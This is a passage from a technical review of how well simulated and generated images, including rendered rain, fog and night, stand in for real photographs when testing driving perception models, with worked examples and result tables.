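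Safaei and colleagues compare two maps by averaging each over a 16 by 16 grid and calculating the mean squared difference between the cells. Suppose there were only four cells, and the real image's map was (0.04, 0, 0, 0) and the synthetic image's map was (0, 0.04, 0, 0). The distance would be (0.0016 + 0.0016)/4 = 0.0008. If the second map were (0.08, 0, 0, 0) instead, the distance would be 0.0004, even though the evidence is in the same cell. A large distance can therefore mean that the evidence is in a different place or that the model needed a larger change in the same place. The team checked this with a version of the distance that ignores overall strength, and their main correlations barely changed.

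The experiment used 96 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 and three models with fixed weights. One model predicts a steering angle, and the other two are the parts of a network called YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. The synthetic images came from ten diffusion generators, which form an image by removing noise step by step. Each generator received a label map from Virtual KITTI 2 and was trained to reproduce the matching rendered image. The results therefore apply to imitations of the engine's images, and the engine's own images might do better or worse.

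#### The 426 cases

The 96 pairs, ten generators and three models give 2,880 cases. Safaei and colleagues ranked them by apparent fidelity, which combines how closely the generated image resembled the Virtual KITTI 2 image and how well the model's output on the generated image agreed with its output on the photograph. They also ranked the cases by how far the evidence differed. In 426 cases (14.8%), both apparent fidelity and the mismatch in evidence were high.

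If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 cases (13.5%) would fall into this group. The actual number was 426, and the excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. Checking appearance and outputs therefore did little to screen out images on which the model used different evidence, but the result does not suggest that good-looking images are especially misleading.

"High" fidelity here also means only higher than in the other cases. Steering agreement averaged 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical angles, and a single pair with that score would differ by about 0.23 in steering value. The average IoU was 0.45 for drivable areas and 0.12 for lane lines. In most cases the outputs did not agree closely, so the experiment has fewer examples of its main subject, matching outputs based on different evidence, than the total of 2,880 suggests.

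Spearman correlations between agreement in output and distance between the maps use all the cases. If similar outputs came with similar evidence, agreement would rise as distance fell, and the correlations would be clearly negative. The table gives them for the main pairs and for 60 more pairs from two scenes that the generators had not trained on. The last column shows how well the distances agree with those from a second kind of map, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

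| Model | Output and evidence, 96 main pairs | Output and evidence, 60 held-out pairs | Agreement between the two kinds of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

On the held-out scenes, all three correlations are close to zero. The result for the drivable area is the most convincing, because both kinds of map largely agree on which pairs differ. For steering and lane lines, the two kinds of map hardly agree. For lane lines, the second method gave a correlation of −0.29 instead of −0.02. Repeating the original search from different starting points gave similar maps, so random error is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. The two methods seem to measure different things, and it is unclear which better reflects what the model relies on.

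#### Does the map find the right evidence?

To check that the maps can detect a real difference, Safaei and colleagues made two altered copies of the steering model. They trained one to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner of the image, and the other to ignore the patch and keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model, with a score of 0.66 each, so the copies could not be told apart by their outputs alone. The first copy's map was 3.5 times as concentrated on the patch as expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the second copy's map was.

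This is good evidence that the method can find one obvious shortcut in the steering model. A similar test did not work for the two YOLOP outputs. A bright patch in a corner is also easier to find than a subtle shift from lane markings to kerbs.

The team also tried to use the maps to improve the generators. They trained a baseline only to reproduce the rendered images, then compared it with nine other generators. Three were trained to preserve the model's output, three to preserve the evidence map and three to preserve the evidence for each class of object. None of the nine brought the evidence significantly closer than the baseline did. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found an improvement, but it used a lighter method of adjustment and a different test, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

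The three generators aimed at the steering model produced visibly broken images. One of them still had the best agreement of all ten generators on the drivable area, with an IoU of 0.58 compared with the baseline's 0.38. A tester who looked only at that score would have chosen this generator, even though its streets no longer resembled their targets.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to these pairs, generators and models, and make no claims about video, other sensors or whole-vehicle safety. They recommend the maps only for finding suspicious cases to examine by hand. A large distance is a reason to doubt a simulated result, but the result may still be wrong when the distance is small. Running the method on Virtual KITTI 2's own images would show whether the findings hold for a game engine's output. At the team's rate of about one second per map, mapping 96 images for three models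 would take about five minutes.

### What studies of the gap measure

Few studies test whether a difference in images leads to a difference in driving. In a 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, on the gap between simulation and reality in tests of automated driving. Of the 235 studies, 76% try to reduce the gap, many by making simulated images look more like photographs. Of the 103 studies that propose a remedy without also measuring the gap, 15 do not substantively evaluate whether the remedy works.

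The review sorts the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three cover all four. A study may therefore show that its images have become more realistic without showing that a car brakes any differently. Even the 61 may not test how their measurements are related, such as whether image quality affects collisions.

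The count omits the original Virtual KITTI study and unpublished tests by carmakers because the team searched only one database, for peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards. A study that measures only perception may be adequate if it makes claims only about perception.

For future benchmarks, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running matching tests in simulation and reality and reporting how often a system passes both, fails both, passes only in simulation, or fails only in simulation. Passing only in simulation may indicate false confidence, and failing only in simulation may indicate a false alarm. An average score can hide both. For example, if ten systems pass only in simulation and ten others fail only in simulation, the overall pass rate is the same in simulation and reality.

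## Does simulated bad weather degrade a model as real bad weather does?

Suppose a detector scores 80 on real roads in clear weather and 60 in rain. In one simulator, it scores 65 and 45. Both scores are 15 points too low, but the 20-point drop matches the real one. In a second simulator, it scores 78 and 74. A tester who compared only the clear-weather scores, as the studies of clones did, would prefer the second simulator, although its 4-point drop is only a fifth of the real one.

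The first simulator matches the loss on the road only when the loss is measured in points. As a share of the clear-weather score, the loss is 25% on the road and 31% in simulation, so the tester should decide before the test whether to compare points or shares.

Simulators can also rank models in the wrong order. A second detector that scored 65 in real rain and 40 in the first simulator's rain would beat the first detector on the road but lose to it in simulation.

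An engineer deciding whether a detector is good enough for a certain road needs simulated scores that match the real ones. Deciding in which weather a car should slow down or stop driving itself depends more on how much the score drops in bad weather. To choose between two detectors, a correct ranking is enough, even if every simulated score is wrong.

Compared with real photographs, simulated images can lower a detector's precision for one class and raise it for another. *Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) compares three detectors on KITTI photographs and on CARLA images in ordinary weather. On average, precision in CARLA was 0.15 lower for cars and 0.18 higher for people. The mean over both classes changed by less than 0.02, which would look like a good match on its own. The CARLA images come from a single 20-second drive, so its pedestrians may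 have been easier to see than KITTI's.

### What engines leave out

The table lists common simplifications in rendered weather and their likely effects. Most of the effects are inferred from how light and cameras work, since few studies have measured them separately.

| Condition | Common simplification | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Falling particles and wet surfaces, but no drops on the lens and no spray from other cars | Too easy |
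| Fog | One formula for distance, with the same density everywhere | Too easy where real fog has thick patches, too hard where it has gaps |
| Night | Fewer and weaker lights | Too easy without noise and blur, too hard if small light sources are missing |
| Any | Little or no glare or sensor noise | Too easy |

Noise matters most when little contrast is left. A car that differs from its background by 100 brightness levels in clear air differs by only five at the limit of visibility, where 5% of the contrast remains. In a noise-free rendered image, every pixel of the car keeps that five-level difference, so a network could in principle find the outline. Random noise of five levels or more in a photograph makes the outline much harder to find.

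At night, real cameras expose each image for longer and amplify the signal, which blurs moving objects and adds noise. Rendered nights can also be too dark. Real traffic signs reflect headlights back towards the driver, but an engine that renders them as ordinary paint leaves them almost black. This may be one reason the eight models tested in GTA V missed most of the traffic signs at night.

Rendered fog can also affect one sensor and barely affect another. According to *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), CARLA does not accurately simulate how fog affects lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Three driving systems that combine several sensors did worse in fog when a physics-based model replaced CARLA's lidar. Both lidars were simulated, so the result shows that the choice of fog model matters, but not how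 closely either model matches real fog.

Some teams check rendered weather by comparing the images themselves. *Adver-City* (2024), a simulated dataset, uses FID to compare its rainy images with those of three real datasets. FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a neural network extracts from them. But two sets can be similar by this measure and still lower a detector's score by different amounts.

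### Real droplets and fading light

In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) measured how well an autonomous racing car's detector found traffic cones in real and simulated bad conditions. They sprayed water on the camera lens for some recordings and made others as evening fell. They also rebuilt the test track in the simulator Gazebo, with the cones at their measured positions. The detector, YOLOv3-tiny, was trained only on real images.

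In good conditions, the model had an mAP of 0.793 on the real track and 0.715 in Gazebo. The team had adjusted the brightness and contrast of the simulated images to get the highest score, so the gap was probably larger before that. The next table shows the real-world scores in bad conditions.

| Droplets on the lens | mAP | Fading light | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 0.796 | Late afternoon | 0.639 |
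| Light | 0.763 | Sunset | 0.273 |
| Moderate | 0.730 | Dusk | 0.043 |
| Heavy | 0.587 | Night | 0.010 |

Only 20 minutes separated the late-afternoon recording from the night one.

The team added the bad conditions to existing images rather than rendering them in Gazebo. Software either drew partly transparent circles at random positions to imitate droplets or darkened the whole image. The team applied these effects to both the good-weather photographs and the Gazebo images, increasing the strength in steps. As the droplets got stronger, the scores on both sets of images fell at about the same rate, with the Gazebo score about eight points lower throughout. With dimming, the Gazebo score was about seven points lower.

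The same overlay therefore lowered the score by about the same amount on real and simulated images, even though the scores themselves differed. The drops could not match at dusk, because the score fell by 0.750 from its level in good conditions on the real track but started at only 0.715 in Gazebo.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the overlays behave like real droplets and darkness, because the team chose the overlays' strength to match the real scores. At a strength of 0.55, the droplet overlay lowered the Gazebo score by 0.225, close to the 0.206 lost to heavy real droplets. But almost any effect that can be adjusted from invisible to opaque will match the real score at some strength.

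Fursa and colleagues argue that simulated weather effects don't have to look realistic as long as the software that uses the detector's output receives equally degraded results. This makes sense for testing a car's mapping and control software with a known detector. But simulated and real weather can produce the same mAP and still cause different errors. If the circles that represent drops land in new places in every frame, a cone that disappears in one frame will probably return in the next, whereas a real drop can hide the same part of the view for several seconds.

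The argument does not work for testing a new vision model, because to set the strength of the overlay, the tester would need the model's score in real rain, which the test is supposed to predict. A better check would be to set the strength with one detector and see whether the overlay then lowers a second detector's score as much as real rain does.

### Fog and snow in Beijing

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real fog and snow with simulated versions, which were also made without a game engine. They recorded about 700 km of driving in Beijing during one winter, then used existing programs to add bad weather and sensor faults to their clear recordings. They trained SMOKE, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image, on clear recordings only. The table gives SMOKE's average precision for cars, in percent, in real conditions and in conditions simulated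 by three of the programs.

| Condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| Blurred images | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

Fog had the lowest score of the five real conditions but the highest of the five simulated by 3D_Corruptions_AD. A team using this program to decide which weather needed more training data would have ranked fog last. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simulated fog added too little noise.

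These are absolute scores, and measuring the drop requires the score in clear weather. With a fourth program, Robo3D, the score was exactly 38.78 in every condition, probably because Robo3D leaves the camera images unchanged. If so, 38.78 is the score on the clear recordings, and real fog lowered it by 31 points while simulated fog lowered it by between 8 and 16.

However, the foggy and clear recordings show different scenes, so fog may not account for all of the 31-point drop. On bumpy roads, SMOKE scored 15.8, which is 23 points below the presumed clear score. The camera and lidar were out of alignment in those recordings, but that should not directly affect SMOKE, which uses only the camera. The streets and traffic also differed from those in the clear recordings, and some labels may not have matched the images because the team drew them on the lidar data.

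The same simulated fog appears to reproduce the effect of real fog much more accurately when the model is trained differently. After training on the real bad-weather recordings instead of the clear ones, SMOKE scored 21.5 in real fog and between 18.9 and 20.0 in the fog from the three programs. A simulation that is accurate for one model can therefore mislead a tester about another, especially if the two were trained on different weather.

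### Does the ranking of models hold?

Few studies seem to test the same models in both simulated bad weather from CARLA, SHIFT or GTA V and real bad weather, then compare the drops in performance or the model rankings. The most relevant evidence on rankings comes from tests that apply filters to photographs.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares segmentation models' scores on such filtered photographs with their scores on ACDC's real bad-weather photographs. The models' mean scores over all the filters had a very strong positive correlation with their ACDC scores. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather for this purpose.

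The results for individual filters in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The correlation with ACDC was strong for the snow filter but weak for the fog and brightness filters. If the ACDC scores cover all four of its conditions, a fog filter can't be expected to predict them perfectly. Still, the weak correlations suggest that the strong overall correlation doesn't come from each filter behaving like the weather it imitates. The mean over many filters may measure how good a model is in general.

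Even when two sets of scores correlate strongly, they can also disagree about which model is best. Suppose five models score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 61 in real weather, and 35, 45, 55, 66 and 63 with filters. The correlation is 0.99, but the model that scores highest with filters is second best in real weather.

Published scores allow a rough comparison between GTA V and real weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested five models trained on Cityscapes on each condition in ACDC, and all five did best in rain and worst at night. The eight models tested in GTA V also did worse at night than in rain. DeepLabv3+, which appears in both studies, had a mean IoU of 50.0 in real rain and 25.0 on real nights, and a reference consistency of 57.5 in the game's rain and 43.3 at night. Because the two studies use different metrics, the sizes of these differences can't be compared.

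A team could, with little new work, run the same eight models on the labelled ACDC images and check whether they rank in the same order as on the GTA V images. Checking whether performance drops by the same amount would take more effort, because the 2021 release of ACDC has no human labels for the paired clear-weather images.

The comparison would have to use the same trained models, not just the same network designs, because the training data can change which design scores higher. On ACDC as a whole, RefineNet scored 43.7% and HRNet 35.3% when both were trained on Cityscapes. After training on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0% and RefineNet 65.3%.

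### Rain from nozzles

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also studies simulated rain, in this case real water sprayed from nozzles above a test lane. It is relevant to rendered rain because neither a sprinkler setting such as "drizzle" nor a slider in a simulator indicates how much rain a sensor is exposed to.

The team chose the drizzle setting and measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. At each point, a laser instrument recorded the size and speed of the drops. The team compared these with about 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou and gave each point a realism score. They then calculated an equivalent rainfall for each path along the lane:

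R_eq = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i.

Here R_i is the rainfall at point i and w_i is the realism score there. Suppose one point has 10 mm/h and a score of 0.6, and another has 16 mm/h and a score of 0.2. The equivalent rainfall is then (6 + 3.2) / 0.8 = 11.5 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 13 mm/h.

| Path | Average rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
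| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The same setting produced sprayed rain of 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, depending on the path. The two wettest paths had the least realistic drops. The spray generally contained too many small, slow drops.

The uncertainty after each ± sign grows if the rain varies along the path, if the drops are unrealistic, or if a lidar responds differently than in real rain. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from a dummy 20 metres away than it would in real rain of that strength. Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, which have the smallest uncertainty. They tested only one setting and one kind of sensor, so the results don't show which path would be best for cameras.

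Rainfall at other rain facilities also differs from the nominal setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at CARISSMA in Germany, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN in France, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h.

### Calibrating a simulator's weather

Fog is the easier kind of weather to calibrate because visibility has a physical definition. The tester places identical dark panels at several distances in the simulator, renders them at one fog setting and measures their contrast against the background. If contrast falls as e^(−βd), two panels are enough to find β:

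β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

For example, a contrast of 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.165 at 60 metres gives β = ln(3.33)/40 = 0.030 per metre. The visibility, again at 5% contrast, is 3.0/β, or about 100 metres. Repeating this at other settings produces a curve that converts slider settings into visibility in metres. The tester can then choose the setting that matches a reading from a roadside visibility meter.

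With more than two panels, the tester can check whether the simulator's fog follows the formula. If it doesn't, a single visibility value can't describe it. The tester must also keep the exposure fixed and undo any brightness curve that the virtual camera applies, since exposure changes and the curve both alter the measured contrast.

Other weather settings can also affect visibility. In the CARLA ranges used by Shapiro and colleagues, the dust-storm setting runs from 10 to 50 in clear images but only from 0 to 20 in foggy ones. A fog density of 30 could therefore correspond to different visibilities in two images. The tester should hold the dust and light-scattering settings at the same values during both fog calibration and the test.

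A setting such as "rain 80%" is harder to convert. Rainfall in mm/h is the depth of water that would collect on flat ground in an hour. If an engine simulates N drops per cubic metre, each with diameter D and falling speed v, the rainfall is

R = N × (π/6)D³ × v.

Rain with 1,000 drops per cubic metre, each 1 mm wide and falling at 4 m/s, has a rainfall rate of about 7.5 mm/h. Drops half as wide falling at the same speed would need to be eight times as numerous to produce the same rate, and the image would look different. A tester should therefore match drop sizes as well as the rainfall rate.

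If the engine draws rain as bright streaks near the camera, without realistic drop sizes, the formula does not apply. The tester can instead film a marked panel in real rain beside a rain gauge, then adjust the simulated rain until a simulated copy of the panel loses as much contrast as the real one and about as many streaks cross it. Puddles and wet surfaces need separate calibration because a road can stay wet long after the rain stops.

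Even after calibration gives simulated fog or rain about the right strength, it may lower a model's score by more or less than real weather does. To check, a tester would need labelled photographs of similar traffic taken at several measured visibilities or rainfall rates, and could then plot the model's score against those measurements for both real and simulated images. If the score falls faster on real images, thickening the simulated fog could make the overall scores match without reproducing the effect that caused the difference. Thicker fog mainly hides distant cars, whereas drops on a lens can also hide a nearby pedestrian. Comparing scores separately for near and distant objects would help show which effect the simulation is missing.

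## Are there other ways to make aligned pairs?

Calibration can correct the strength of rendered fog or rain, but the street behind it still looks rendered. Three other methods may produce pairs that look more real. A tester can add weather to a photograph with a filter, have a generative model redraw the photograph in different weather, or render a pair and then use a neural network to make both images look more like photographs.

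Plain rendering can align images very closely. The CARLA dataset made for *PAM-ToD* (2026) shows the same 20-second drives with the sun overhead, 2 degrees above the horizon and 1 degree below it. Up to 60 vehicles and 55 pedestrians move through each busy scene, and their positions match exactly in all three versions. The table compares plain rendering with the alternatives.

| Method | Realism | Alignment | Repeatability |
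|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rendering | Limited by the engine | Exact if the scene repeats | Exact if the simulation is deterministic |
| Filter on a photograph | Real street, but the light of the original | Exact | Exact if random streaks and flakes use a fixed seed |
| Generative weather editing | Often convincing | Approximate | Changes with the seed |
| Rendering, then enhancement | Closer to photographs | Depends on the enhancer | Depends on the enhancer |

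### Weather filters on photographs

A weather filter recolours the pixels of a photograph but leaves every object in place, so the original labels still fit. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) trace robustness tests that use such filters to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of altered photographs. Tests of driving models have often started from Cityscapes photographs. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to them, and RainCityscapes adds streaks of rain.

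To test models that predict a car's path, Liao and colleagues applied filters to 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. The next table gives their settings for four filters and the results for their own model, which uses cameras, lidar and radar. Path error is the average distance between the predicted and actual path over three seconds. On unaltered data, the model's path error was 0.39 metres and its collision rate was 0.14%.

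| Filter | Easy, medium and hard settings | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.91 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.46 |
| Rain | Density 0.01, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.42 | 0.17, 0.19, 0.19 |
| Fog | Level 1, 3, 5 with a grey mask of 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.39, 0.41, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.21 |
| Snow | Level 1, 3, 5 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.18 |

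Nearly all the harm from darkness came at the hardest setting, so the average error over the three settings, 0.57 metres, isn't typical of any of them. In rain, the error was slightly lower at the medium setting than at the easy one, so a higher setting doesn't always make the task harder.

Only the darkness row shows the effect of changing the images alone, because the team also altered the lidar data for rain, fog and snow. The fog filter affected a camera-only version of the model more than the full model, raising its average error from 0.43 to 0.62 metres, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 for the full model.

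A filter's settings don't correspond to physical amounts of weather. For example, a uniform grey mask of 30% leaves every object with 70% of its contrast, whether it is 10 or 100 metres away. Real fog reduces the distant object's contrast far more, and a filter can imitate this only if it is given the distance to each pixel.

Filters also keep the original lighting. Suppose a sunlit patch of road has a brightness of 200 and the shadow beside it 80. A filter that cuts brightness to a fifth turns these into 40 and 16, so the "night" image still has a sharp shadow from the sun. It also lacks lit street lamps, headlights and their reflections on the road.

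Adding rain to photographs causes a similar problem. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *High-resolution Rainy Image Synthesis* that many programs draw rain as a grey layer and add it to the photograph. Real drops refract light and take on the colours of nearby lamps, so streaks at night are often coloured. The rain in the RainCityscapes dataset varies with distance, but the dataset contains only daytime images. Four rain-removal networks worked well on daytime images but poorly on coloured streaks in real night photographs. A vision model could likewise pass a test with grey streaks but fail on coloured ones in real rain.

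Filters are still a sensible choice for testing a model on camera noise, or on fog of known density if the photographs come with good depth maps. They are a poor choice for measuring the effect of nightfall, because it mostly changes the light in ways that filters can't reproduce.

### Redrawing the weather with a generative model

A generative model can remove shadows, make the road look wet and cover the pavement with snow, but keeping the rest of the image unchanged is difficult.

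In *IntrinsicWeather*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to do this by separating surfaces from light. Their first network estimates five maps from a photograph. Three describe materials: the base colour (albedo), roughness and how metallic each surface is. The fourth gives the direction each surface faces, and the fifth gives the light falling on it. A second network takes the material and direction maps, together with a text prompt such as "a rainy day", and draws the scene under new light.

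In the simplest case, a pixel's brightness is its albedo times the light falling on it. A road with an albedo of 0.3 has a brightness of 0.30 in full sun and 0.12 in a shadow that gets 40% as much light. Under cloud that lets through 60% of full sunlight everywhere, the whole road should have a brightness of 0.18, and the shadow should disappear. The accuracy of the edit depends on how well the first network separates albedo from light. If it mistakes part of the shadow for darker asphalt and gives it an albedo of 0.2, that part will have a brightness of 0.12 and appear as a dark patch on the cloudy road.

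On rendered test images, where the true maps are known, the estimated albedo had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28 decibels, or a typical error of about 4% of the brightness range (10 levels out of 255). The surface directions were off by about 4 degrees on average. Both results are far better than those of the earlier methods compared, but they come from the same kind of rendered images that the network trained on.

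The strength of the weather is adjustable. The model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the program shifts a neutral prompt towards the target weather:

E = Embed(neutral) + α × (Embed(target) − Embed(original)).

Increasing α makes the road gradually wetter or the snow deeper. However, α has no physical unit, so a tester would still have to measure how far one can see at each value.

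#### Does the structure survive?

Chianese and colleagues rendered their pairs because generative models may add artifacts, change textures or move object boundaries. They cite earlier work on image translation to support this. Zhu and colleagues provide newer evidence by scoring several image editors on how well the result matches the requested weather and how much of the original structure it preserves. Higher scores are better on both measures.

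| Editor | Match with the requested weather | Preserved structure |
|---|---|---|
| IntrinsicWeather | 27.66 | 73.63 |
| Flux-Kontext | 24.46 | 85.50 |
| WeatherWeaver | 26.78 | 67.01 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 27.14 | 53.70 |
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 23.79 | 22.41 |

Flux-Kontext preserved the most structure, but Zhu and colleagues report that it often failed to add or remove the weather. An editor that returned the photograph unchanged would score highest on structure, so the two columns have to be read together. IntrinsicWeather matched the requested weather best and came second on structure.

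Some of the examples support the objection. When asked to remove dense mist, Qwen-Image-Edit and WeatherWeaver changed the number of pedestrians and their poses. In a snowy scene, they changed the colour of a car. In a test of pedestrian detection, the changes to pedestrians would bring back the main problem with photographs taken on different days.

The examples from IntrinsicWeather look much better, but the structure score can't show that object boundaries stay within a pixel or two of their original positions. The score compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. A pedestrian of 30 by 80 pixels covers about 0.1% of a high-definition image and could change considerably with little effect on the score.

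Zhu and colleagues also used their method to turn ACDC's bad-weather photographs into sunny ones before running a segmentation model. The mean IoU rose from 24.1% to 30.1%. The model was scored against labels for the original photographs, so large objects must have stayed roughly in place. Small shifts are still possible, because the benefit of clearer images could outweigh the harm from misplaced edges.

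Their detection results are harder to interpret. Before editing, the reported average precision is 56.6% at an overlap of 0.5 and 13.2% at 0.75, yet the mean over all ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 is 47.0%. Average precision can't rise as the overlap requirement gets stricter, so the mean could be at most 34.9%. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or have a different meaning.

The objection therefore holds for some popular editors, but it hasn't been tested at the pixel level for the best one. Edited photographs may be good enough for training, but a test that compares outputs pixel by pixel needs stronger evidence of alignment. Video is even less suitable, because IntrinsicWeather edits one image at a time and doesn't guarantee consistency between frames.

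### Rendering first, then adding realism

The third method starts with a pair from an engine, so the scene is aligned before any neural network touches it.

#### From CARLA to edited photographs

Shapiro and colleagues, who replayed CARLA drives in different weather, used a diffusion model to make the images look more real. The model drew a new image from CARLA's label map and sometimes invented or distorted objects, especially bicycle riders. To limit the damage, the team blended each new image with the original render:

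blended pixel = w × diffusion pixel + (1 − w) × CARLA pixel.

The weight w given to the diffusion image depends on the class. If w is 0.2 for a rider, a pixel with a brightness of 180 in the diffusion image and 100 in CARLA becomes 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 100 = 116, so the rider stays close to the CARLA version. The team also adjusted the colours to match a randomly chosen photograph of the same kind of weather. This adds useful variety for training, but in a test it would give each image a colour cast unrelated to the scene.

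The team used the blended pairs to train a translation network called DAUNIT, then used it to turn clear photographs from ACDC into foggy, rainy, snowy and night-time versions. The final images are therefore edited photographs, though the network learned from simulator data how weather changes a scene.

Shapiro and colleagues judged the images by how much they helped other models learn. A detector trained with images from the version without diffusion reached an average precision of 33.0% on ACDC. The versions with diffusion gave 32.2% or 32.3%, depending on the diffusion model. Simple image filters gave 32.5%, so the extra realism did not improve detection.

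For segmentation, the final training set combined several of these methods, including the filters, and raised the mean IoU from 75.1% to 76.5%. The filters alone raised it to 75.9%, but they did slightly better than the combined set at night (60.6% against 60.5%) and in rain (79.5% against 79.0%). The combined set's largest advantage was in clear weather (81.7% against 78.2%). These results are only weak evidence of whether the images would make good test pairs, because a model can learn from an image even if its edges have moved.

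#### GTA V in real time

*REGEN* (2025) makes GTA V look more like the Cityscapes photographs while the game is running. A slow network had already enhanced 19,252 game frames using the engine's information about depth and materials. Pasios and Nikolaidis trained a faster network to turn each original frame into its enhanced version. The faster network needs only the finished frame and runs at about 30 frames a second, compared with 0.9 for the slow one.

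The original frames had an FID of 74.5 relative to Cityscapes, where lower means more similar. The slow network reduced this to 38.3 and the fast one to 39.6. FID measures realism, not alignment. The training treats the slow network's images as perfectly aligned with the game, so the fast network could learn to reproduce any boundary the slow one moved.

The choice of target photographs creates another risk for weather tests. Cityscapes shows streets in good weather, so an enhancer that makes every frame look more like Cityscapes may also weaken the rain or brighten night scenes. FID would then fall partly because the enhancer had weakened the condition being tested.

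A later study comes closer to measuring alignment. In *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap*, Pasios (2026) enhanced images with the diffusion model FLUX.2 and then with REGEN. He ran a segmentation model on 2,126 images from Virtual KITTI 2 and a detector on 456 aerial images from GTA V, and scored every result against the original labels.

| Images | Virtual KITTI 2: mean IoU (%) | GTA V: mAP@50 (%) |
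|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| Enhanced towards KITTI | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| Enhanced towards Cityscapes | 55.9 | 47.7 |

Pasios concludes that the enhanced images still fit their labels. That is probably true of most large objects. But the segmentation model was trained on Cityscapes, so it should score higher on images that resemble Cityscapes. If this resemblance added six points and shifted boundaries subtracted two, the score would still rise by four.

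Such models are also hard to control. FLUX.2 was instructed not to change any geometry, yet Pasios describes strong changes in geometry as one of the model's contributions. It was also instructed to add film grain and, where appropriate, a shallow depth of field, which blurs distant objects. A tester measuring the effect of fog would not want the enhancer to change how sharp the distant cars are.

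*RealMaster* (2026) uses a video model to add the weather. The model was trained on GTA V scenes but also works on CARLA, and changing the text prompt adds rain or snow, including wet reflections and settled snow. This could supply the snow that CARLA lacked, but the tester would no longer be able to use the engine to control how much falls and where.

#### Digital twins

In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired real images with images rendered from a digital twin, a virtual copy of two districts in South Korea with matching roads, buildings and terrain. For each recorded drive, they used GPS to place the camera car in the twin and replaced every car, bus and truck with the most similar model from a library. They then trained a diffusion model to turn the renders into images like the original photographs, guided by the rendered colours, depth and labels.

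They measured all three things that matter here:

- **Alignment.** Real and simulated vehicle boxes overlapped with an IoU of 60.4%, and their corners were 0.57 metres apart on average. A box 100 pixels wide that shifts sideways by 25 pixels has about the same overlap.
- **Realism.** The FID relative to the real photographs fell from 101.3 for the renders to 12.7 for the generated images.
- **Downstream accuracy.** A detector trained only on generated images had an mAP of 45.5%, compared with 48.8% for one trained on real images from the same districts.

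The team also took detectors trained on real images and tested them on each version of the same scenes. One of them, DETR3D, had an mAP of 53.4% on the photographs, 30.8% on the renders and 37.0% on the generated images. The enhancement closed less than a third of the gap between renders and photographs, although the misplaced vehicles account for some of the rest.

These pairs match a photograph with a render of the same moment, rather than a clear street with a foggy one. The recordings were made in daytime, and the reconstruction doesn't include pedestrians. But a tester could change the weather in the reconstruction, which models the buildings of a real district.

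The comparison of enhancement methods shows a trade-off between realism and fidelity to the render. SDEdit, an older method, changes the render less. It kept the road layout and shapes but had an FID of 57.2, because its images still looked simulated. Lim and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice for segmentation, where the labels have to fit every pixel.

### What separate enhancement does to a pair

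An enhancer normally processes the clear and foggy images separately. It may give a car a new grille in one and a smooth bumper in the other, or sharpen a distant pedestrian only in the clear version. The two images then differ in more than the fog the tester chose to change.

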